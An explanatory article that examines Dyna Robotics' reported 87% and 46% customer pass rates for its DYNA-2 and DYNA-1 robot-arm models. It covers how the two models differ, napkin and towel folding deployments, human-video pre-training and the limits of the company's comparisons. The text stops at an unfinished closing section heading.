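# DYNA-2 and DYNA-1 at customer sites: the 87% and 46% pass rates reported in August 2026

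## The company, its two models and the terms of the comparison

Dyna Robotics (2026), the Californian company that makes both models, announced DYNA-2, an AI model that steers robot arms, in a press release on 10 August 2026. It reported that DYNA-2 achieved "an 87% quality pass rate, compared with just 46% for DYNA-1" in "a zero-shot customer deployment". The version of the release now in circulation includes a correction, which Dyna described only as a minor text change.

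The 87% is the share of results that met the standard for production at the customer, not the share of tasks that the robot completed. In the same release, Dyna reported a 99.9% completion rate for both models across its "real-world evaluations", but it gave no completion rate for the customer deployment alone.

### Dyna Robotics

Lindon Gao, York Yang and Jason Ma founded Dyna in 2024. Gao and Yang had earlier built Caper AI, which made shopping carts that detect what a customer puts in them, and sold it to the grocery-delivery company Instacart for $350 million in 2021. Ma had done research at Google DeepMind and was lead author of Eureka, a paper on training robots to do dexterous tasks such as spinning a pen. *Instacart bought his self-checkout startup for $350M* (Goldman, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Gao had left Instacart six months earlier, which puts Dyna's start at about September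 2024.

While rivals built humanoids or general-purpose models, Dyna trained a pair of stationary arms for one repetitive task or a small set of them, such as folding laundry or chopping food. Gao told Goldman that the robots would cost tens of thousands of dollars, while some competitors' machines cost hundreds of thousands. He also said that the robot models of the day worked at 10 to 30% of human efficiency, and that the biggest challenge was getting them to run reliably in a real business. Dyna has since moved from off-the-shelf arms to its own hardware, which has arms on a mobile base, according to *Welcome, Dyna Robotics!* (2025), a post by Salesforce Ventures, one of its investors.

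The venture firms CRV and First Round Capital led Dyna Robotics' $23.5 million seed round in March 2025, at a valuation that Gao put at around $100 million. In September the same two firms and RoboStrategy led a $120 million Series A round. The venture arm of the chip maker NVIDIA and an Amazon fund also invested, according to The Robot Report's *Dyna Robotics closes $120M funding round to scale robotics foundation model* (2025).

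### From camera to arm

A conventional factory robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. This works for rigid parts that always arrive in the same place, but it works badly for cloth, which hardly ever lies the same way twice.

A robot model predicts the robot's movements instead of following a fixed path. It takes in the current camera images, an instruction in ordinary words ("fold the napkin") and the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs the next stretch of movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write this as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is everything the model observes at time t and Aₜ is a "chunk" of actions, or a list of commands for the next H time steps. Predicting a whole chunk at once gives small errors fewer chances to accumulate. It also lets a model that computes only a few times a second control an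 arm that needs commands much more often.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such set-up at Physical Intelligence, another robotics company. It has two arms, each with six joints and a simple gripper. One camera sits between the arms and another on each wrist. The arms accept new joint positions 50 times a second, so a chunk of 50 commands would cover one second of folding. The model then takes fresh images and predicts again, without any hand-written rule for finding the corner of a napkin.

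The model's abilities come from two stages of training. Pre-training is the broad stage, before engineers fit the model to a robot and a task. In post-training, the model learns particular tasks from data recorded on robots. Physical Intelligence pre-trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot. Engineers then trained the model on demonstrations of a single task, and later on the robot's own attempts, some of which included corrections from a human operator.

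During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Amin and colleagues started each new round of post-training from the same pre-trained checkpoint because they found that this kept the model from drifting.

DYNA-2's pre-training used more than a million hours of first-person human video, while its post-training used at most ten hours of robot data for each of 14 benchmark tasks. These figures come from the site gmagazine, which reposted the news site MarkTechPost's account of Dyna's technical report.

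DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 also belong to different families. DYNA-1 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers make a VLA by taking a model that has learned from images and text and training it further to output movements. DYNA-2 is a world-action model, or WAM, which learns to predict future video as well as movements. Most current WAMs start from a model that generates video.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), who built a WAM at NVIDIA, use two commands in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* to show why the starting point matters for a robot arm. A VLA can move a Coke can to Taylor Swift because its web data included the singer and its robot data included the movement. It fails when told to untie a shoelace if its robot data did not include that skill. Captioned still images contain plenty of information about what things are but very little about how they move.

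Ye and colleagues are arguing for their own design. Kadam and Parsa list weaknesses of WAMs, including weaker language and reasoning and video models that take a lot of compute to run. They also found that controlled comparisons of robot models with and without future prediction remain rare, so a comparison of DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 is of some interest outside the company.

A WAM does not have to generate video of the future every time it moves. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) includes designs that predict video only during training, as an auxiliary task.

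### One napkin, four measures

Dyna's release did not name the customer or the task behind the 87% and 46% pass rates. Napkin folding can serve as an example task, since Dyna featured it when launching DYNA-1 in April 2025.

The arms must take exactly one napkin from a stack and recover when several come up together, as Dyna's staff explained in a blog post that SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted. The arms then have to flatten the napkin, fold it and add it to a pile.

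Task success is the coarsest measure. An attempt succeeds if the napkin ends up folded and on the pile, however crooked the fold. For the quality pass rate, a person checks the napkin against the customer's standard, which might require the edges to line up within a centimetre. Throughput is the number of acceptable napkins per hour or shift, so it depends on both speed and quality. An intervention is any occasion when a person has to help, reset or correct the robot, for instance to free a napkin caught in a gripper.

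Suppose a robot folds 100 napkins in two hours without human intervention, and all 100 reach the pile. Its task success rate is 100%. A supervisor then checks the pile and finds that the last fold is two centimetres out on 54 napkins, so the quality pass rate is 46%. The robot folded 50 napkins an hour, but its throughput is 23 an hour because only napkins that pass count.

Even a small error, such as a gripper often closing a little short of the corner, can spoil many folds without stopping the work.

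At an 87% pass rate and the same speed, the supervisor rejects 13 of every 100 napkins instead of 54, and throughput rises to between 43 and 44 an hour. The restaurant might care more about the rejects than the passes, because someone has to find and refold each bad napkin. This work isn't counted as an intervention, since nobody had to help the robot.

Physical Intelligence saw something similar with real shirts. In the ordinary task, the robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts and stack it in a corner of the table. After training on demonstrations, the model's success rate was close to its maximum. For another experiment, Amin and colleagues also required the collar to be centred and face up, and they laid the shirt flat in a position from which the model often failed to fold it correctly. After two more rounds of training, with 600 attempts in each, the model succeeded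 97% of the time under the stricter rule. Because the starting position was also awkward, it is impossible to say how much of the original difficulty came from the stricter rule alone. Still, a plain count of completed folds would include shirts with the collar face down.

The benchmark *RoboEval* (2025) reports a comparable result for movement. Two models packed a box with success rates of 54% and 48%, too close to tell apart given a margin of 14 points on each. One moved with about a quarter of the other's jerk, a measure of how abruptly the motion changes, and over a path less than half as long. This is evidence that yes-or-no scores can miss large differences in how models move, but not evidence about quality as a customer would judge it, because a smooth motion doesn't guarantee a neat fold.

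Robot companies use these words differently, so comparing their percentages is risky. Amin and colleagues asked human raters to judge each attempt on several points of quality and merged the answers into one "success" label, so their success rate includes some of what Dyna counts separately as quality. Their throughput is successful tasks per hour, so it depends on the same standard. In the launch announcement for DYNA-1, *Dyna Robotics Unveils DYNA-1* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025), Dyna reported success, speed relative to a person and interventions separately, and mentioned clients' quality standards apart from all three.

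Some accounts of DYNA-2 confuse pass rate with success rate. In a comparison separate from the 87% and 46%, Dyna's release puts DYNA-2's "customer-quality pass rate" at 1.55 times DYNA-1's. The gmagazine repost describes the 1.55 as a ratio of success rates. If success means finishing the task, that description is inconsistent with the 99.9% success rate for both models in the same trials.

### A new site, not a new task

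Dyna calls a deployment "zero-shot" when the model has had no training data from that site, though it may have trained extensively on the task. Yang explained it that way at the DYNA-1 launch, saying that the robots learn a task in one environment and then perform it in others. Robotics & Automation News (2025) likewise applied the term to a customer's premises where DYNA-1 had never trained.

For the napkin robot, this could mean practicing thousands of folds in Dyna's own building, then starting work in a restaurant where the table is lower, the light comes from a window and the linen is stiffer. The robot has to fold its first napkin there acceptably, without any practice in the restaurant. The test is demanding, and it matters commercially because a model that needs new data from every customer is slow and expensive to install.

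Ye and colleagues use "zero-shot" in a stricter sense. Their zero-shot results include tasks absent from the robot's training data, in surroundings that are also new. The gmagazine account of Dyna's research uses the term differently again, for a test in which the team scored pre-trained checkpoints on robot data before giving them any robot training. That test measured the error in the predicted movements, not the quality of a finished product.

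The 87% and 46% pass rates measure only how well the models worked at a new site. According to gmagazine, the two models had the same post-training budget, and both passed close to 100% of the time in Dyna's own facilities. They could already do the job before they reached the customer, so the figures are not evidence that DYNA-2 could do work it had not been trained to do.

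## 2025 to mid-2026: DYNA-1 in the laboratory and at its first customers

Dyna launched DYNA-1 on 29 April 2025 with a time-lapse video of two robot arms folding napkins around the clock. In the accompanying post, which the site SuperX reproduces, Jason Ma reported that the arms folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention, at 60% of a person's throughput. Ma also reported a quality rating of 4.3 out of 5, "set by the client", which most coverage left out.

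SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model for powering robots* (2025) described the run as an internal test, so the robot was not working in a restaurant at the time. According to Pierce's *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (2025), the arms had to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and place it in a bin. If each fold halves the cloth, the finished napkin is 16 layers thick, and a crooked first fold remains even if the other three are straight.

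### Over 700, over 800 or over 900 napkins

Sources differ on the count. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, and SiliconANGLE both reported more than 700. Dyna's press release, which RoboticsTomorrow carried, gave more than 800, and the investor Salesforce Ventures later gave more than 900.

| Napkins | Source | Napkins per hour, over 24 hours | Seconds per napkin |
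|---|---|---|---|
| Over 700 | SiliconANGLE, Allinson | 29.2 | 123 |
| Over 800 | RoboticsTomorrow | 33.3 | 108 |
| Over 850 | Ma, Pierce | 35.4 | 102 |
| Over 900 | Salesforce Ventures | 37.5 | 96 |

The counts of 700, 800 and 850 napkins probably describe one run. All three are reported with the same 24 hours and 99.4%, and a robot that folds 850 napkins has also folded more than 700. Still, three different figures appearing within days of the launch is odd, and none of the sources rules out several runs.

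The figure of 900 napkins could come from the same run, counted to a later hour. Salesforce Ventures wrote that the robot ran for more than 24 hours, and at 35.4 napkins an hour it would have passed 900 after about 25 and a half hours. The figure could also come from a newer run, since Salesforce Ventures gave the success rate as 99%.

By Ma's count, the robot finished a napkin every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human throughput, the person in the comparison folded about 59 an hour. That pace seems slow, and Dyna's release did not explain how the company measured it. The robot's advantage is that it can work around the clock. In 24 hours at 60% of human speed, it does as much as a person does in 1.8 eight-hour shifts.

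The average quality rating of 4.3 doesn't determine the pass rate. The average would be 4.3 if 70% of the napkins earned a 4 and the rest a 5, in which case a restaurant might accept every one, but also if 82.5% earned a 5 and 17.5% earned a 1. Dyna reported that the napkins met production standards set by clients, but didn't report what share passed.

### A second model to keep score

The advance in April 2025 was more in the length of the run than in the folding. Allinson reported that Dyna's earlier models typically lost stability after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. At 35 napkins an hour, that is about one correction every 35 to 70 napkins.

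If every napkin carries the same risk, a robot that gets stuck once in 70 napkins has about five chances in a million of folding 850 without help. To have an even chance, it would have to get stuck only about once in 1,200 napkins. The 99.4% success rate implies about five failed napkins during the run, and since nobody intervened, the robot must have continued after each failure by itself.

Dyna credited this to a reward model, a second model that scores how well the robot model is doing. The scores allow reinforcement learning, in which the robot model tries something, receives a score and adjusts towards whatever scored well. Folding a napkin has no rules that supply a score, as a game such as Go does, so engineers need another way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

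A reward model can score progress during a fold. Marking each finished napkin as a success or a failure is simpler, but a single mark at the end doesn't show which commands ruined the fold. A 102-second fold involves about 5,000 commands at 50 a second, the rate at which Physical Intelligence's arms accept them.

Dyna called its reward model proprietary and described its purpose but not how it computed a score. To illustrate the general idea, suppose the gripper lifts a napkin from a stack by its corner and a second napkin comes up with it. The score, which had been rising, drops. When the robot shakes its arm and the extra napkin falls back, the score recovers. Training on those scores makes the robot more likely to shake its arm the next time it lifts two napkins together.

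Allinson said the scores guided the robot as it explored different ways of doing the task, helped it detect and recover from errors, and helped produce training data. A robot that works all day records far more attempts than people can reasonably review, but software can use the score for each moment to pick out the parts worth learning from.

Before Dyna, Ma had worked on a similar project at Google DeepMind called Generative Value Learning, which he posted about in November 2024. It used general models of images and text, such as Gemini, to estimate progress on more than 300 robot tasks.

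The napkin stack was a good test of all this. Napkins are thin and cling together, so a gripper that presses slightly too hard catches two edges. The overhead cameras show the top napkin and very little of the one under it. If the robot folds both together, it may complete all four folds and still produce something unusable. It has to detect the mistake, separate the napkins and start again from a crumpled shape it may never have encountered in that exact form.

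Dyna reported that its robot at first needed frequent help, then ran alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours at limited throughput, and finally for more than 24 hours at high throughput. It attributed these gains to repeated rounds of training with the reward model. That is plausible, but the evidence is the company's own before-and-after account, and other parts of the system may have improved in the same months.

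### The claim that it worked anywhere

Dyna also claimed at the launch that DYNA-1 could use its skill in a new place. In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE, its staff wrote that the model had folded napkins "in a real customer environment without any prior training in that specific setting". They attributed this to the huge variety of actions and consequences the model had encountered while running.

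The public evidence was weaker than the claim. On 12 May 2025 Ma posted a video of DYNA-1 folding cloth in surroundings absent from its training data, with a Dyna banner behind the robot and a metal table under it. The table was a sensible choice because its reflective surface changed the camera images and its smoothness changed how the cloth slid. Ma wrote that the model worked as usual and recovered from its own mistakes.

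But the video lasts less than four and a half minutes, enough time to fold two or three napkins at the pace of the 24-hour run, unless Ma sped up the footage. It was filmed at a metal table in front of a company banner, not at a customer's premises, and Ma gave no success rate or quality rating for the new surroundings.

In September 2025 Dyna ran the robot live on stage, with no training or set-up for the venue. Ma reported 100% success. Live demonstrations are risky and this one took some confidence to try, but it was a small test. The recording runs for 20 minutes, long enough for about 12 items at the napkin robot's pace. A robot that succeeds only 80% of the time would complete 12 items without a failure about once in 15 tries.

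Lindon Gao made the broadest version of the claim that same month, saying that when the robot enters a new environment, "it simply works out of the box, with no additional data" (Francis, 2025, *Dyna Robotics raises $120 million to advance robotic foundation models*).

### Hotels, gyms and a laundromat in Sacramento

By then DYNA-1 had customers. Dyna said its robots were running 16 hours a day in hotels, restaurants, laundromats and gyms, while the German news site heise online reported up to 16 hours a day. Ma said there were live sites in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Sacramento. Besides folding, DYNA-1 had learned to fill cups, which includes passing objects between arms and using tools.

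As the robots spread, more sources repeated the 99% figure, but they disagreed about where it came from. Samsung Next's *Why we invested in Dyna, building the foundation for general-purpose robots* presented it as a result from restaurants, laundromats, gyms and hotels, not from "controlled lab demos". SiliconANGLE and heise online attributed it to internal tests. Samsung Next, an investor in Dyna, is probably mistaken.

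The most useful account of DYNA-1 at work comes from customers Craig and Michelle Taylor, who own Monster Laundry in Sacramento. They discussed their robot on the Laundromat Resource podcast, in the episode *The Robots are HERE! with Craig and Michelle Taylor*. The episode came out in January 2026 but, judging by details in it, was recorded around October 2025, when the robot had been in the shop for two months.

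The Taylors had a clear reason to want the robot, since a load takes 25 minutes to wash, 30 to dry and over an hour to fold. With the robot, an attendant pushes a cart of dry towels into its enclosure, starts another load and picks up the folded pile later. Craig Taylor, an engineer by training, compared Dyna's fees with what he would pay people for the same folding and found that the robot would break even if it handled all his commercial clients' laundry. At the time of the recording, it folded for seven of them.

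It worked from about seven in the morning to four in the afternoon, or nine hours a day rather than 16. Visitors kept telling Michelle Taylor that it was slow and that they could fold faster.

Craig Taylor thought that the robot's speed depended mostly on how quickly it resolved problems. For example, it would pick up two towels, take a while to detect that there were two, and then have to discard one. He said that ordinary folds had become faster, but problems like this slowed the whole process.

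Michelle Taylor, who called herself a stickler, wanted seams to match and towels folded "the monster way". She estimated that about 90% of the seams were perfect. She gave this estimate in speech, hoped the robot would bring in customers, and was describing seams rather than the share of towels that were acceptable. Still, hers is one of the few comments on DYNA-1's quality from someone who had to hand the results to a client.

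It also came after two months of local training. Dyna kept a trainer in the shop who folded towels while the system recorded his movements. Dyna then used the recordings to train new versions of the model. Craig Taylor said speed, quality and the range of items had improved since the start.

That seems to conflict with Gao's "no additional data". Both can be true if the robot could fold a towel on the day it arrived but had to learn the particular folds the Taylors wanted. "Works out of the box" would then be true of finishing the task but less true of meeting the customer's standard.

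In January 2026 Dyna Robotics published its first customer story, about Monster Laundry. The company reported more than 200,000 towels folded in three months for ten of the laundry's customers. That is about 2,200 towels a day, which would mean one every 15 seconds in a nine-hour day, nearly seven times the rate of the napkin run.

Towels that need a single fold should go much faster than napkins that need four, and the robot may have been working longer hours by then. Dyna also wrote of "robots", so more than one may have shared the work. The total shows that the laundry used them heavily, but each robot's speed can't be calculated without knowing how many there were and how many hours they worked.

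### What Ma took from deployment

Ma looked back on this period in an interview with the podcast Silicon Valley 101, which TMTPost published in October 2026 as *对话Dyna Robotics* ("A Conversation with Dyna Robotics"). He said customers care whether the robot can do the complicated and varied jobs on their premises. They don't know what vision-language-action models and world models are or care which one Dyna uses, he said, and the model is only one part of what they pay for.

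Ma had an interest in making this point, since it was partly an argument for Dyna's decision to build its own hardware as well as its models. But the Taylors' account fits it. They talked about seams, fees and how high a pile could get before it toppled, and they compared the robot to a washing machine.

Ma regards real deployment as the only evaluation that counts. He compared robots to self-driving cars. Waymo and Tesla could give a good demonstration more than ten years ago, but it took a long time to get from there to a car that anyone in San Francisco can hail. Ma thinks a robot that really works should be boring, so he took it as high praise when the *New York Post* called Dyna's robot the most boring in the world.

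Ma said that even a perfect model isn't enough at a working site, because the operator has to be able to see what the model and the robot did that day, and whether programs on the robot's computer were competing for its resources. Engineers call this observability, and he said Dyna had also covered it in a blog post on deployment.

A robot model has to deliver its next chunk of movements on time. If another program on the same computer slows it down, the arm may pause or act on old images, leaving the napkin crooked. Someone who sees only the napkin will blame the model and perhaps spend weeks retraining it.

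Dyna Robotics advertised for an engineer who would travel to customers at short notice, swap a robot's arm or trace a faulty cable, and write up incidents afterwards. Experience of setting up an on-call system from scratch was a bonus.

### From above 99% to 46%

In the results reported in August 2026, DYNA-1 passed 46% of the time at a new customer site. Part of the gap from 99.4% exists because the 99.4% measured whether DYNA-1 finished the task, while the 46% measured whether its work met a quality standard. DYNA-1 still finished almost every time in the wider evaluations that Dyna Robotics reported, so there is no sign that it had lost the ability to do the task.

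But the change of measure can't be the whole explanation, because DYNA-1 had also met the quality standard nearly every time in Dyna's own facilities.

DYNA-1 may have lost quality in the zero-shot test partly because nobody recorded training data on site. At Monster Laundry, a trainer spent weeks recording folds, and quality rose as he did so. In the zero-shot test, any difference in the table, light or material went uncorrected. DYNA-2 had no on-site training either, yet it lost far less quality when moved to customer sites.

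## Mid-2026: how DYNA-2 differs from DYNA-1 and how the two compared in Dyna's own tests

For the comparison with DYNA-2, Dyna built DYNA-1 from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that processes images and text. It has four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DYNA-2 started from a model that generates video, which Dyna pre-trained on more than a million hours of video of people using their hands, with no robot footage.

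### Turning hands into training data

The footage comes from cameras that people wear while they cook, tidy, fold or assemble things. The newsletter topicqueue reported in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that Dyna recorded some of it and got the rest from partners. The largest supplier was the data company Maxinsights, according to 新智元's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026). That article, which reads like an advertisement for Maxinsights, reports that more than 5,000 people film for the company, including homemakers, restaurant cooks, fruit pickers and car mechanics.

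Training data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control, and one robot yields only a few hours of data a day. 新智元 put Maxinsights' capacity at 450,000 hours of video a month, so a million hours would take about ten weeks.

A video of a hand contains no robot commands, so Dyna's pipeline tracks the hand in three dimensions and works out approximate commands, which topicqueue calls pseudo-action labels. It uses the path of the wrist as the path of the robot's arm and treats signs of a grasp as a command to close the gripper.

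The tracking is hard because fingers disappear behind a bottle or blur when they move fast, and because the camera moves too. If a cook turns to the right, a hand resting on the table slides left across the picture, and a program that ignored the camera's movement would record the hand as moving. Software therefore has to estimate the camera's path through the room and subtract it.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, an independent comparison of robot models trained on such video, give a formula for the wrist's movement:

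Δp(t) = Rᵀ (p(t) − p(0))

Here p(t) is the wrist's position in the room at time t, and R is the camera's orientation at the start. The subtraction gives how far and in which direction the wrist has moved since the start. Multiplying by Rᵀ expresses that movement as seen from the camera's starting viewpoint, for example as 20 centimetres forward and 5 to the left. The same label can describe the movement of a person's wrist or a robot's. Dyna's exact formula may differ, but any such system has to solve the same problem.

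Only part of DYNA-2's training data was video alone, although Dyna's press release described the model as "training on pure video instead of scarce action data". Many of the hours came with labels, but nobody had to steer a robot to make them, which saves a lot of work. In one experiment, Dyna combined 250,000 labelled hours with 750,000 hours of video alone, a million in total. It is unclear whether the finished DYNA-2 used the same mix.

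### One network for video and one for action

DYNA-2 contains two networks that exchange information. The video network processes camera images and the instruction. The action network processes the robot's joint positions and commands, and reads from the video network while it runs. The action network never receives the instruction directly, according to gmagazine's account of the technical report, so an instruction such as "fold the napkin" can affect the arm only through the video network.

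Suppose a training clip shows a person about to fold a towel. The model receives the frames so far, the instruction and the position of the wrists. Dyna's training software then takes the next moments of video and the matching hand movements, mixes random noise into them, and trains the networks to recover the originals. Dyna uses a method called flow matching, which engineers commonly write like this:

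x_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τx

loss = ‖v(x_τ, τ, c) − (x − ε)‖²

The true future is x, the noise is ε, and τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Given the context c, the network outputs v, its estimate of the direction from the noise to the true future. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared error of that estimate. To produce a movement, the trained model starts from noise and takes small steps in the estimated direction, updating the estimate at each step, until it has a clean chunk of commands.

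DYNA-2 has one such loss for video and another for action. It can learn from the towel clip both how the hands moved and how the cloth sagged, slid and creased. A VLA trained on the same clip learns only from the hand labels.

When the robot is working, DYNA-2 produces only the commands. The action network is trained without access to the predicted future, so it can run without a prediction. The video network still processes the current images but doesn't generate new ones, which would delay the robot. On one H100, a powerful NVIDIA chip, the full model took 10.2 seconds to generate three seconds of video from three cameras. Dyna also built a compressed version that takes 0.11 seconds, although its videos contain only 75% as much motion as real footage.

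Jason Ma described DYNA-2 in the release as a model that "imagines how the physical world moves before taking action". According to the account of the technical report, it does this during training, not while folding.

Dyna Robotics also reported that training on video raised scores by 133% on tasks where the robot had to make different movements for different commands. An effect this large makes sense if instructions pass through the video network. But Dyna gave no starting score, so the increase could be small in absolute terms, such as from 3% to 7%.

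### What the extra hours bought

Dyna pre-trained four versions of DYNA-2 on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of human video. Each larger set contained the smaller ones and kept the same proportions from each source. This is a good design because a gain from one version to the next can't come from a switch to better sources.

Dyna first tested these versions on recordings of robots doing 39 tasks, before giving them any robot training. Each version predicted the robot's next movements in each recording. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual movements, so lower is better. Dyna then post-trained each version on the 14 benchmark tasks and ran it on real robots.

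| Human video in pre-training (hours) | Error on robot recordings | Mean score on 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% |

The mean score more than doubled while the post-training stayed the same. The robot learned to untwist a bottle cap with a pair of five-fingered hands from only about ten minutes of robot data.

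Dyna Robotics claimed that performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data". The table shows improvement, but it is uneven. Dyna fitted the error on robot recordings with a power law, error = 0.306 × D^−0.0713, where D is the number of hours of video. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in video cuts the error by 15%. The actual cuts were 3%, 29% and 6%. Dyna also reported a bend between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, where about four-fifths of the total reduction occurred.

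Most of the real-robot gain from the last tenfold increase, from 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours, appears to come from one task. The mean rose by eight points, while the lockbox went from 0% to 90%. If the lockbox counts as one-fourteenth of the mean, it accounts for more than six of those eight points, and the other 13 tasks together went from about 48% to about 50%. The lockbox result is still remarkable, because none of the three smaller versions ever turned the key. The release's widely repeated rise from 20% to between 80 and 90% also came from a single manufacturing task, according to topicqueue.

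Four data points aren't enough to tell what the error would be at ten million hours, the company's next target. The power law predicts about 0.097, but another cut the size of the last one would give 0.110.

Dyna also tested whether video helps when it has no action labels at all. It held the labelled data at 50,000 hours and added only video:

| Video-only hours added | Error on robot recordings |
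|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 |
| 1,000 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.170 |
| 50,000 | 0.120 |

This cut the error by 65%, and it is the best evidence that learning to predict video is useful in itself. Models that learned to predict video and action together also did better than models that learned only action. This was true on all 39 tasks and at every amount of action data Dyna tried.

But the starting error of 0.340 is oddly high, nearly twice that of the version pre-trained on only 1,000 hours in the earlier table. The likely reason is that the model with no added video learned from action labels alone. gmagazine reports that such models overfit badly, meaning that they fit their training data too closely and do poorly on anything new. If so, part of the drop comes from correcting a poor training method. When Dyna repeated the experiment with 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 hours of video cut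 the error from 0.10 to 0.084. This 16% reduction is useful but much smaller than the 65% in the first experiment.

### A new body and a new building

These experiments test how well a model trained only on human hands can predict what two robot arms will do, although the arms have different joints and their grippers have no fingers. In the 50,000-hour experiment, the added video improved only the predictions for robot arms. The error on human recordings was 4% higher than without the video.

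Ma told TMTPost that transfer works better the more the robot resembles a person, which is one reason Dyna chose a partly human-shaped robot on a wheeled base. He also said Dyna's work on five-fingered hands is pure research and that it has no plan yet to deploy them. The bottle-cap result is therefore evidence about learning from human video, but Dyna's customers won't get a robot that can do it soon.

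At a new customer site, the building usually changes but the robot's body stays the same. To measure how well a model handles this, Dyna would have to post-train a robot on a task in one place, test it there, then test the same robot on the same task somewhere else and record how much its performance dropped. The 39-task test doesn't include this comparison. Its recordings come from places the model hasn't seen, and 27 of the tasks belong to a public dataset made outside Dyna, so they probably involve some change of tables and lighting. But the score doesn't separate the effect of the new places from that of the much larger change from hands to grippers.

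The 14-task results show how much better a robot learned when it started from a better pre-trained model. They don't isolate the effect of changing buildings either.

There is still good reason to expect human video to help at new sites. Maxinsights' collectors film in more than 2,000 environments, according to 新智元, so their footage shows far more kinds of kitchen, lamp and cloth than any robot company could set up in its own building. Yuan and colleagues found that variety matters a great deal. With similar amounts of human video, models trained on a single source had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist-movement error of models trained on mixed sources, though they caution that the robot data also differed between the two groups.

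### The matched test

Dyna compared an early version of DYNA-2 with DYNA-1 on seven tasks. The two models had the same pre-training data, post-training data and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training, such as how large a correction the model makes at each step). Dyna used three pre-training checkpoints of each model, which makes the comparison less likely to be skewed by a single unusually good or bad checkpoint.

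Pooled over the seven tasks and three checkpoints, DYNA-2 had 1.55 times DYNA-1's success rate and 1.12 times its grade, according to gmagazine. In comparisons on the same task at the same stage of training, DYNA-2 won 65%, lost 29% and tied 6%.

The release says DYNA-2's "customer-quality pass rate" was 1.55 times DYNA-1's, while the technical report uses the word "success" for the same comparison. The release's term is probably the right one. Both models finished the task 99.9% of the time, but DYNA-1's rate in this comparison can't have been above 64.5%, because DYNA-2's would then exceed 100%. The 1.55 must therefore refer to something stricter than finishing the task, and "success" probably means that a result met some standard of quality.

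The 99.9% figure probably doesn't cover all seven tasks. It means one failure in a thousand attempts, and to make a thousand attempts across all seven, each model would need about 48 per task at each checkpoint, which is a lot of robot time. The release also describes DYNA-1 failing at tasks such as chopping food and clearing a workspace and needing a person to get it going again, which is hard to reconcile with one failure in a thousand. The figure may come from tasks that Dyna's robots already did for customers.

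Neither account gives the pass rates behind the ratio. DYNA-1 might have passed 20% of the time and DYNA-2 31%, which would be too low for a restaurant to use, or the rates might have been 60% and 93%, which would be high enough.

The grade rose much less than the pass rate, as would be expected if many results were near the standard. When a fold improves from just below the standard to just above it, the result changes from a fail to a pass, but the grade hardly changes.

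The number of comparisons is also unclear. Seven tasks and three checkpoints make 21 pairs, but no split of 21 gives 65%, 29% and 6%. The smallest number that fits those percentages is 17, with 11 wins for DYNA-2, 5 losses and a tie, and luck alone would give DYNA-2 a result at least that good about one time in ten. If the comparisons were between individual attempts, there could have been hundreds. Either way, DYNA-1 won nearly a third of the comparisons that weren't ties, so DYNA-2 wasn't better at everything.

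### Is 1.55 a lower bound?

Dyna argues that the test understates DYNA-2's advantage because its engineers had tuned the pipeline for DYNA-1. Settings that suit one kind of model can make another kind perform worse.

Yuan and colleagues found independent evidence for this when they compared two ways of picking moments from a training video. One spread the moments evenly over a complete action, such as picking up a cup and putting it down, and the other took them at a fixed interval. The WAM did better with evenly spread moments, while the VLA did better with a fixed interval. A team that had spent a year improving a VLA could easily have chosen the fixed interval and kept it for its first WAM. The test also used an early version of DYNA-2, which is another reason to expect better results from the finished model.

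But a result is a lower bound only if nothing else in the test favoured DYNA-2, and several things may have.

The first is size. DYNA-1 started from a four-billion-parameter model, and Dyna's release doesn't give DYNA-2's size. Other WAMs of 2026 vary widely in size. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) has seven billion parameters, and the video model that Yuan and colleagues used has 14 billion. If DYNA-2 is closer to 14 billion, some of its advantage may come from being bigger.

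The release mentions "matched training steps and datasets", but training DYNA-2 probably took more computation for the same number of steps. At each step, the model has to predict video as well as commands, and video contains far more data.

The starting models must have been different, because that is part of what separates a VLA from a WAM. The test therefore compares two systems that also differ in their earlier training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting video during Dyna's own training.

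The choice of starting model can matter a lot. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) complain that WAM developers often change the video model, the training and the way of generating actions all at once, which makes their designs hard to compare. Without changing how their own system generated actions, they raised its success on a set of long simulated tasks from 68.4% to 97.8% by training the video model further on robot footage and making it predict strictly forward in time.

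Even the matched data may have favoured DYNA-2. A WAM can learn from video without action labels, but a VLA of the usual kind can't. If the shared data included such video, DYNA-1 had less to learn from. The comparison would still be fair, since the new design is meant to use cheap, unlabelled video, but the result would depend on how much of the data had labels.

So "lower bound" is too strong. The tuning probably held DYNA-2 back, but nobody outside Dyna can tell whether that outweighed a possible advantage in size and computation. This uncertainty may not matter to a customer, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether video prediction caused the improvement. As topicqueue points out, Dyna also ran the test and chose the people who judged it. It has released neither model.

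### Which DYNA-1?

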